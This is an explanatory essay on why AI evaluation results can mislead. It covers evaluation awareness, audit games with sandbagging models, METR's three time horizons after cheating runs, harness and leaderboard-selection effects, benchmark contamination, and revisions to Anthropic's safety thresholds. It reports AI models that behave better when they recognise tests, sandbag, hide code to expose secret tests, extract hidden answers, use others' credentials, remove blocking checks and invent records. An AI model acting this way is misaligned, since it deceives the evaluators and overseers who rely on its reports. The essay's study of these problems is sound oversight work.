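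*Evaluation awareness* is an AI model's recognition that it is being tested. It need not change what the model does, but if it does, more testing may not help. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *h* of real tasks, and equally often in tests it does not recognise, but never in tests it does. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests, the auditor will measure

measured rate = (1 − *r*) × *h*.

If the true rate of misbehaviour is 5 percent, but the model recognises 80 percent of the tests and behaves well in those, the auditor will see misbehaviour in only 1 percent of tests. In 300 tests she can expect three cases instead of 15. If the model recognises 99 percent of the tests, there is an 86 percent chance that she will see no misbehaviour in 300 tests. If it recognises every test, she will see none however many she runs. Volkswagen's software defeated the laboratory test because it, too,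 recognised when it was being tested.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published experiments on whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. The Decoder reported that when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from a model's written reasoning, it took more covert actions, and when they added such remarks, it took fewer. Some of the improvement seen after safety training may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests.

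A test can also make models look worse than they are in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether a model respects warnings it comes across while working on a task. All six models did worse in the test. The differences ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

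The models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 percent of test runs, compared with 5 to 24 percent of real tasks. Their guess about the test's purpose mattered more. When a model correctly inferred that it should respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. When it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, it succeeded 22.8 percent of the time, presumably because it took the warning for such an instruction.

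These models might have differed in other ways, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its score. Telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation raised the score substantially, and telling it the wrong purpose lowered it. The comparison with real use is less certain because they could match the tests and the real tasks only approximately.

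*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment in which a single sentence had a larger effect on Claude Fable 5.2. In an environment designed to tempt the model into cheating, it took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt opened with a sentence announcing a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. This does not necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have a flawed grader.

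An auditor cannot correct for evaluation awareness by adding a fixed amount to every score, because the gap may be positive or negative, and among Hsu and Arnesen's six models the largest gap was more than three times the smallest. The auditor also cannot be sure how often a model recognises a test, because it may do so without mentioning it. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and considers its ways of measuring this imperfect.

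The problem affects models from more than one developer. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research firm Neo Research found evaluation awareness in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, discusses evaluation awareness as a limit on the company's fixed tests. The problem also seems to be growing. Infobae's account of the OpenAI statement adds that each generation of models is better at spotting invented data, inconsistent replies from software tools and obstacles that look staged.

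Developers are trying to make tests more realistic. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a measure of how easily its audit conversations can be told apart from real ones, and used it to check whether giving the auditor real company resources made the conversations more realistic. Anthropic also builds test scenarios from records of its staff's work with the models. But OpenAI has warned that a model can recognize even a test built from real conversations if the simulated tools reply inconsistently.

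Records of real use avoid this difficulty, much as measuring emissions on the road with portable instruments avoided Volkswagen's software, which detected laboratory tests. But they cover only situations that have come up, and opportunities for dangerous behaviour may be too rare to appear in them. They also reveal misbehaviour only after it has occurred.

Developers could also train a model until a monitor no longer detects a problem, but the behaviour can continue undetected after such training. A monitor that detects nothing is therefore more informative if the developer has kept it out of training, like a held-out test. Taylor and colleagues simulated this condition by forbidding the red team to train its models against the probes. Their results for probes may not apply to a developer who has used those probes to correct a model.

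### Planted behaviour and behaviour that arises in training

All these games measure how well auditors find planted behaviour, which is probably easier than finding behaviour that arises by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its internal workings, a change that interpretability tools may pick out easily. A fault that developed gradually throughout training might be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues add that a model with goals of its own might resist the further training that restored Cedar's and Oak's scores. Anthropic's saboteurs also made no attempt to hide.

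Planted behaviour can also be harder to find. The red team trained its models to underperform directly, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing, and the blue team had no such reasoning to read. A model that had to work out when to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning. Taylor and colleagues think today's models would probably not sandbag undetectably without special training, but cannot rule it out. Ordinary clean models are also less likely to have habits chosen to mislead an auditor. In a practice game without such habits, the blue team raised no false alarms and caught one of the two sandbaggers.

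*AuditBench* suggests how much the origin of a behaviour can matter. With the same 14 behaviours, the average success rate ranged from 22.2 to 51.3 percent, depending on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows whether a fault that arises in training would resemble those in the easy models, the hard ones or neither, so a tool's average success rate may not carry over to a developer's own model.

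Auditors have found some misbehaviour that nobody planted. Infobae reports that OpenAI's auditing agents discovered models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked them and invented records without telling the user. These discoveries show that automated audits can find real problems, but nobody can count the problems the agents missed.

Developers could narrow this gap by keeping old versions of their models. When a fault comes to light in real use, they could give the faulty version and similar versions without the fault to auditors who have not heard about it. This would measure hits, misses and false alarms for behaviour that arose in training. It would leave out faults that nobody noticed. The auditing agents would also have to be models that had not learned about the fault from their training data.

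## AI benchmark scores that depend on how gaming is counted

Developers and their customers compare AI models on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks that produce a score. When a model passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the test, the tester has to decide how to count that run, and the published score depends partly on that decision. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, published one model's score using three ways of counting such runs, and the highest was more than 20 times the lowest.

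### Three time horizons for one model

METR (2026) was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship. Its measure is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means the time a person needs. A model with a horizon of three hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person three hours, however long the model itself takes. To find the horizon, METR measures how often the model succeeds at each task and fits a logistic curve to the results, as Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, explains. One way to write such a curve is

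P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and β sets how quickly success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half.

METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions that exposed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A year earlier, METR had reported that recent models were cheating on its tasks to get impossibly high scores. Cheating is obvious when a score is impossibly high, but when a score is plausible, someone has to look at what the model did. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw written reasoning. However, its report gives only a definition and examples, without the number of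 runs it flagged or the procedure it followed, so outsiders cannot check how it decided which runs counted as cheating.

| How METR counted the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts an eight-hour task 20 times, solving it honestly eight times, failing honestly six times and cheating six times. Its success rate is 40 percent (8 of 20) if cheating counts as failure, 57 percent (8 of 14) if the tester discards the cheating runs, and 70 percent (14 of 20) if cheating counts as success. If the odds of success fall by a third each time a task doubles in length, the horizon is 4 hours under the first rule, 13 under the second and 34 under the third.

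Each rule rests on a different assumption about what the model would have done without cheating. The first assumes that it would always have failed, and the last that it would always have succeeded. Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have succeeded as often as it did in the runs where it didn't cheat, which is doubtful if models cheat most when they are stuck. In METR's data, discarding the runs also left no results for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. This is why the upper end of the second interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

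METR considers none of the three figures robust. The highest is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. Even the estimate under its usual rule has a wide interval, partly because strong models now solve some of the hardest tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR can't find a model's limit without tasks the model fails, and that the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can change how often a model cheats, so other wording might have produced different figures.

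The choice of rule also affects how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a time horizon of 11.3 hours puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. If the best models' time horizon doubles every four months, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 18 months of progress.

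METR concluded that the model was probably not far beyond the state of the art. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, whose model it was evaluating. But the trend would not hold for a model that really had jumped ahead.

Publishing all three figures shows the effect of the counting rule, but it does not correct for cheating that METR missed. An undetected cheating run counts as a success under every rule, so even 11.3 hours could be too high. METR also warns that if later models misbehave less openly, they may have learned to evade detection. It was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly overt and that OpenAI had not trained the model against its written reasoning. Such training would have encouraged the model to hide its intentions in that reasoning.

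### Two sets of test conditions

Scores can also differ widely when nobody cheats. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of moves the model needs with the number people need. It can also depend on the *harness*, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

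With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long games instead of cutting off the beginning. The two headline scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap between the harnesses is large at every setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
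|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had complained about the standard conditions in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. With both settings changed, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

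This difference is not in itself manipulation, because ARC Prize ran both versions, labelled them and published both results. OpenAI also uses the two settings in its own products and did not invent them for this benchmark. The Standard harness compares developers' models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness measures a model with the memory features its developer built for it.

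Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other can still mislead readers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. On the same harness, the scores are 62.7 and 7.8 percent, which is still a very large improvement. A similar caution applies to a statement by ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt that OpenAI quoted when it launched Astra. He said the model had effectively reached human parity because it beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96 percent of levels, but that figure comes from the Provider Adapter runs.

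Running one model under both conditions shows how much the conditions affect its score, but it cannot rule out shortcuts under either. The Provider Adapter harness makes one check for shortcuts harder, because it preserves private reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see.

### Publishing only the best of many scores

A developer can also improve its score by taking a test several times and reporting the best result. This practice led to a dispute at Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, and a 100-point lead means that users should prefer the higher-scoring model about 64 percent of the time.

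Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers had tested many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena before release, with no obligation to publish the scores. They collected about 5,800 comparisons between January and March 2025, including anonymous models' answers about their identity, and attributed 27 private versions to Meta in the period before it released Llama 4. They acknowledge that many of them work for Cohere, whose models also compete on the site.

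The best of several noisy scores is too high on average, even if all the model versions tested are equally good. Suppose a developer submits identical copies of a model, and each copy's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The better of two copies will score about 6 points above the true value on average, the best of 10 about 15 points and the best of 27 about 20.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to LMArena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference is ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlap. This is correct, since chance would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. But it does not answer the objection, because a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from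 noise.

LMArena's stronger argument is that the site keeps collecting votes after a model's release, and the model was not chosen on the basis of these new votes. If the best of 27 copies leads by 20 points after 3,000 votes and then receives another 3,000, the combined score will be about 10 points too high. With 27,000 new votes in total, the error falls to 2 points. LMArena itself estimates that 50 tests add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the effect then falls to zero.

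Singh and colleagues' simulations suggest a larger gain, but they are weak evidence of its size. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose.

New votes do not remove the advantage of testing several versions if the versions really differ. When Singh and colleagues submitted two variants of a larger Cohere model, one scored 1,097 and the other 1,059. A developer who tests many variants can find the one the site's voters like best, and it will keep scoring well in later votes. LMArena sees this testing as a service that helps developers find their best model. But users who want accurate code or careful translations may have different preferences from the voters, and rivals who submitted only one version did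 not have the same chance to adapt.

The published score might not belong to the model that people can use. In April 2025 Meta's Maverick reached second place, which puzzled users because they did not find it that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* mentions the possible explanation that Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality".

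LMArena also replied that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, so nobody can report the highest score from testing. The programmer Simon Willison objected that a developer can still choose which model to release by its score and leave the others unpublished. Readers then cannot tell the best of 27 attempts from a single attempt, just as they cannot tell a threshold fixed in advance from one chosen after the result. With all 27 scores, they could correct for the selection. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend that the site publish every score permanently. LMArena promised only to mark a score as provisional until it has 2,000 fresh votes, and only if the developer tested more than 10 versions in parallel, so a developer who tests exactly 10 would avoid the label.

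### Faulty questions and remembered answers

Selection can inflate a score even if every question is sound. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming, had flaws in the questions themselves. It contains 500 problems from open-source projects, each based on a bug that programmers had already fixed. A model receives a description of the bug and the unfixed code, and it passes if its repair satisfies tests it cannot see.

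OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent of the problems, the tests required details a correct solution did not need. One set of tests, for example, checked for a function named *get_annotation*, which the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features the description left out.

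These 82 flawed problems make up about 16 percent of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84 percent, not far above the best score at the time, 80.9 percent. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning that the parameter had appeared in a particular version of the software.

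A nearly impossible question can therefore serve as a trap. A correct answer suggests that the model had prior access to it, although the model may have guessed a conventional name. This is a rare case in which results alone can point to a problem, because the auditor knows roughly how a model without that access would perform.

The total score would not have revealed these errors, because flawed tests lowered it and remembered answers raised it. The two effects could partly cancel, as the effects of point shaving by favourites and by underdogs can in basketball.

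OpenAI looked for remembered answers by using GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-5 had the official solutions and 15 turns per problem to draw details out of the other model. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some tasks. Researchers call this *contamination*, meaning that test material was in the training data. It can happen by accident when a developer trains on public code, so it is not necessarily manipulation. The questioning cannot show how many points a model gained from contamination, and it misses remembered material that a model uses but does not reproduce when questioned.

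OpenAI chose the 138 problems it audited because o3 often failed them, so the 59.4 percent figure does not apply to the other 362. The model may have passed some of those because the tests were too lenient or because it had memorized the answers, and an audit of failures would not find these cases.

OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit that screened all the tasks and models' attempts at them. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

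This audit also looked for tests that were too lenient. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, and the AI review in 4.1 percent. Another 23 to 25 percent of tasks were broken in other ways, mostly because they demanded something the model could not reasonably know. If an honest model failed all of those, it could score at most about 77 percent. The best model scored 80.3 percent, so either some of these tasks were passable after all or the model had help. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

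OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it audits, so it has an interest in explaining away low scores. But in these audits it also reported faults that had inflated its own models' scores, and published examples that other programmers can check.

### Writing new questions

A *held-out test* uses questions the model has not seen, so that it cannot answer from memory. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built one to check GSM8k, a widely used set of school maths problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new problems of the same kind without help from AI, and compared each model's scores on the two sets.

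The comparison works only if the new problems are equally hard. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers, then checked the match in three ways:

- people who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, when guessing would give 20 percent;
- people solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones;
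- two models that predated the original test did about equally well on both sets.

The old models served the same purpose as the control classrooms in the Chicago retests, because they could not have been trained on the answers to either set.

Some models did up to 8 percent worse on the new problems, and almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems tended to have larger drops, which fits with memorisation. But the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop, so a held-out test can also show that a model has not overfitted much. Even models that had overfitted could solve many new problems. Phi-2, for instance, lost 6 percent and still solved more than half.

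For a model that solves 80 percent of 1,205 problems, chance alone moves the score by about two points either way, so the test could miss a small benefit from memorised answers. The problems also stop being new once they leak or are published. To test commercial models, Zhang and colleagues had to send the problems to the companies that run them. They kept some in reserve in case the others leaked, and promised to publish the full set by June 2025 at the latest.

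ARC-AGI-3 allows a more recent comparison because ARC Prize publishes some of its games and ranks models on others. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the leaderboard games. Practice on the public games could explain the difference, but the leaderboard games could also be harder. Distinguishing between these explanations would require checks like those of Zhang and colleagues.

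Some kinds of gaming work even when the questions are new. Visitors to Chatbot Arena write new prompts every day, but developers could still pick the best of many versions of a model. A model that can extract hidden answers can do so on a task it has never seen. It may also detect that it is being tested.

Tasks that people mark by hand are harder to exploit in this way. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one of these, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. A model cannot pass that task by finding a hidden answer file, but it could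 still learn to write what the markers like, just as a developer can tune a model to please voters on Chatbot Arena.

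## Safety thresholds set by AI developers, and outside audits of them

Developers usually want high benchmark scores, but a high score on a test of a dangerous capability can require them to hold a model back or pay for extra safeguards. The largest AI companies have written their own rules for when this happens, called safety frameworks, and they also do most of the testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, and found that 68 percent were internal.

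### How a safety framework works

A framework names a *capability threshold*, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The developer tests its models for that ability, and stricter safeguards apply once a model has it. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under ASL-3, it uses filters that block dangerous questions and answers and guards the model more closely against theft. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

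The developer has discretion at every step, starting with the wording of the threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) covers models that "significantly help" a team with expert support to make weapons of unprecedented destructiveness. Reasonable people can disagree about how much help is significant.

The developer also chooses the tests. Since October 2024, Anthropic has not tied its thresholds to tests specified in advance. Its staff must instead argue that a model is far enough from the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that fixed tests can miss new dangers or signal danger too early. But without fixed tests, an outsider cannot know beforehand which result would count as crossing the threshold.

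A result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out what a model can do. Suppose a model solves a dangerous task in 20 percent of attempts. If testers give it ten attempts and count the best one, it succeeds 89 percent of the time. The model would fall below a 50 percent threshold by the first method and above it by the second, though testers could honestly report either result. On its policy's history page, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its tests up to October 2024 lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as choosing the best of several answers or letting the model reason step by step. It considered the risk of a serious underestimate low.

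Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide what the evidence means. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the company justifies a risk mainly by pointing out that competitors are taking it too.

Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy and led the drafting of version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he recalls "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the capabilities in question, because the policy would otherwise have required a pause. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. His account is good evidence of the pressure because it does not flatter his employer, but it is weaker evidence that nobody gave in to it.

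### The promise to define the next level

In the 2023 policy, Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Keeping that promise would have set each threshold before anyone knew how the relevant models would score. On 22 May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards and said the model did not need ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* objected that the current policy still did not define ASL-4 and questioned what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny.

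Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed what the levels meant. It denied that it could change the policy at will, because the board has to approve every revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body created to hold the company accountable. Anthropic later added that the current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the policy did not include the "warning sign evaluations" that were also part of the original promise, which are tests that would show when a model was getting close to a threshold.

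The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that the company dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before the release. The company explained that dangerous capabilities do not naturally come in levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That reason is plausible, but Anthropic's history page mentions only the new promise. According to Obsolete, readers had to open a marked-up copy of the policy to find a discussion of the old promise.

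Anthropic made another revision even closer to the release. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which defines the thieves a model must be protected against. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, arguing that people who wanted help with weapons were more likely to trick the model than to steal it, and that few employees would be capable of theft.

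Karnofsky later wrote that some people had expected the old standard to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access, which he said was unrealistic in the time available. If they were right about what the old standard required, Anthropic could not have met it by the release date. The revision resolved the question by setting a standard that Anthropic could meet.

Anthropic was not sure that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, but applied them as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices make weapons. A company that only wanted to escape its own rules could have declared the model below the threshold.

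### The case for revising

Karnofsky had defended frequent revisions when he was already advising the company but had not yet joined it full-time. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that mature risk management could take decades, as it has in other industries, while AI companies constantly release new products. He therefore wanted them to treat their frameworks like early versions of software, by publishing them quickly, noticing what goes wrong and fixing it. He suggested that critics focus less on a lack of rigour and more on how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the open questions it has listed.

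Anthropic revised the policy three times before the end of 2025 and five times between February and July 2026, which is a good record by this standard. But a company that wanted to keep its thresholds just out of reach of its models would also revise them often, so the number of revisions doesn't show whether Anthropic is doing this.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, was the largest revision. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did, and it now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay a very capable model that lacks a strong safety case if it has a clear lead over its competitors. If all its relevant competitors can show that their own models are safe, it promises to do the same.

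In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for changing the policy. First, the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had done less than it had hoped. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic noted that it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to reach, but thought this would defeat their purpose. It preferred to change the policy openly before its models reached those levels.

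Karnofsky adds that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. He wanted to act early because a change at the last moment would have looked worse. He also expected the company to assess risk more honestly if an unwelcome conclusion no longer forced it to stop work. Frankel and Kartik's model of manipulable data supports this reasoning, since people have less reason to distort information when less depends on it. But the information then does less to restrain the company, and critics have not accepted that tradeoff. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reproduces Nathan Calvin's list of complaints, which includes the loss of the promise to slow down or stop.

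### How to tell learning from tuning

A company can revise a threshold because it has learned something or because a model is about to cross the existing one. Although outsiders cannot see the motive, they can see when the company made the revision, whether the new rule is stricter, how openly the company announced the change and what reasons it gave.

| Revision | Main changes | Effect on the rules | Circumstances |
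|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; new threshold for AI research | Mixed | The last tests had been three days late |
| 31 March 2025 | End of the promise to define the next level's tests; new weapons threshold | Mixed | Seven weeks before Claude Opus 4 |
| 14 May 2025 | Security standard exempts more insiders | Looser | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 |
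| 24 February 2026 | End of the promise to pause alone; regular risk reports | Mixed | Before reaching the higher levels, according to Anthropic |
| 29 April 2026 | Trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers | Stricter | Two months after version 3.0 |
| 26 May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel weapons | Mixed | Anthropic wanted a better match with the threat |
| 8 July 2026 | Narrower definition of faster AI research | Mostly looser | Four months before Anthropic declared the threshold met |

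Timing alone is weak evidence of manipulation. If a company released a major model every four months and revised its policy on random days, a revision would fall within the eight days before a release about 7 percent of the time. But staff preparing a release have to apply the rules, and that is when they discover that a rule is unclear or unworkable. So an honest company would also make many of its revisions shortly before a release.

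The direction of the changes is more informative, especially over several revisions. If the first version contained honest mistakes of every kind, correcting them should tighten some rules and loosen others. Anthropic has done both, but many of the stricter changes concern reporting and oversight, while its promises to stop or to define tests in advance became weaker. Karnofsky's explanation is that the first version was too ambitious. If so, honest corrections would mostly loosen it.

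Some revisions make a threshold stricter in one respect and looser in another. In version 3.0, the threshold for novel weapons covered models that significantly help a team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May 2026, the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19, which makes the threshold stricter. But the model must now be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, which is much more than significant help. A model that speeds up a team's work but cannot replace such a specialist might have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one. To judge the timing of this revision, an outsider would need to know what test results Anthropic had when it drafted the new wording.

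She could avoid the question of motive if the company applied both versions to its next model and published both verdicts, much as METR published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the verdicts agreed, the revision would have made no difference to that model. If they differed, readers would know what the new wording had changed.

The easiest signs to check are whether a developer gives notice of changes and explains them. Anthropic publishes old versions of its policy and lists the changes, so outsiders learn more about them than about most bookmakers' spreads. It has also reported its own lapses. But the company sometimes describes a change as smaller than it is. It writes on its history page that neither of two changes to the policy in April 2026 significantly altered its substance, but acknowledges in the changelog that the new wording for one threshold involved "some substantive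 changes".

Developers sometimes declare that a model has crossed a threshold. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in the company's own framework. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. Google thought later versions might reach the full threshold within months, and sped up its work on safeguards. An early-warning threshold gives outsiders a dated sign that a model is approaching the full threshold, so they would notice if the company then moved the full threshold.

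Such an announcement is more informative than a pass, because a developer that always adjusted its thresholds to its models would never have to make one. But announcing that a model is dangerously good at hacking may also impress customers. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) use the Google case to argue that companies should not set these thresholds alone. They point out that food and drug manufacturers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their products' safety. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds, with a margin of safety for unknowns.

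### Measuring how much research AI does

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is especially hard to define precisely. The danger is that AI systems speed up the development of better ones, so that capabilities improve faster than people can make the systems safe. In version 3.0, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers. Suppose that in a normal year the computing power used to train a model triples and better methods triple what each unit achieves, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain. Researchers who get twice as much done would not necessarily achieve that, because they may still have to wait for computers or experiments.

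The July revision set out two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that the company observes or expects the pace to double, plausibly due in large part to automation. The new pace must be twice the fastest that AI developers sustained without much help from AI, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

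Suppose that without AI's help, progress on some index never exceeded 10 points a year for long and would by now have slowed to 6. With AI's help, it is 12. AI has doubled the pace from what it would have been, but the threshold is 20. Anthropic explicitly decided not to count such a case, arguing that a steady pace gives little reason to expect an explosion. That is reasonable, but it means that AI could be responsible for half of all progress without crossing the threshold.

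In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI development work, based on ratings made by Anthropic's own models. A model might overrate work by other versions of itself, or misjudge how much a person contributed. An outsider cannot correct for such errors without knowing whether they make the figure too high or too low. She could have people rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's ratings, much as engineers in Gujarat rechecked the auditors' readings.

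In the same month, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of the pace caused by AI. This is compatible with Claude leading 26 percent of the work. If that 26 percent took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74 percent of the time, a speedup of about 35 percent. To double the speed, people would also have to do the remaining work 48 percent faster. The share of tasks led by AI is therefore weak evidence about whether the threshold has been reached, unless one also knows how long those tasks take and whether the remaining work has sped up.

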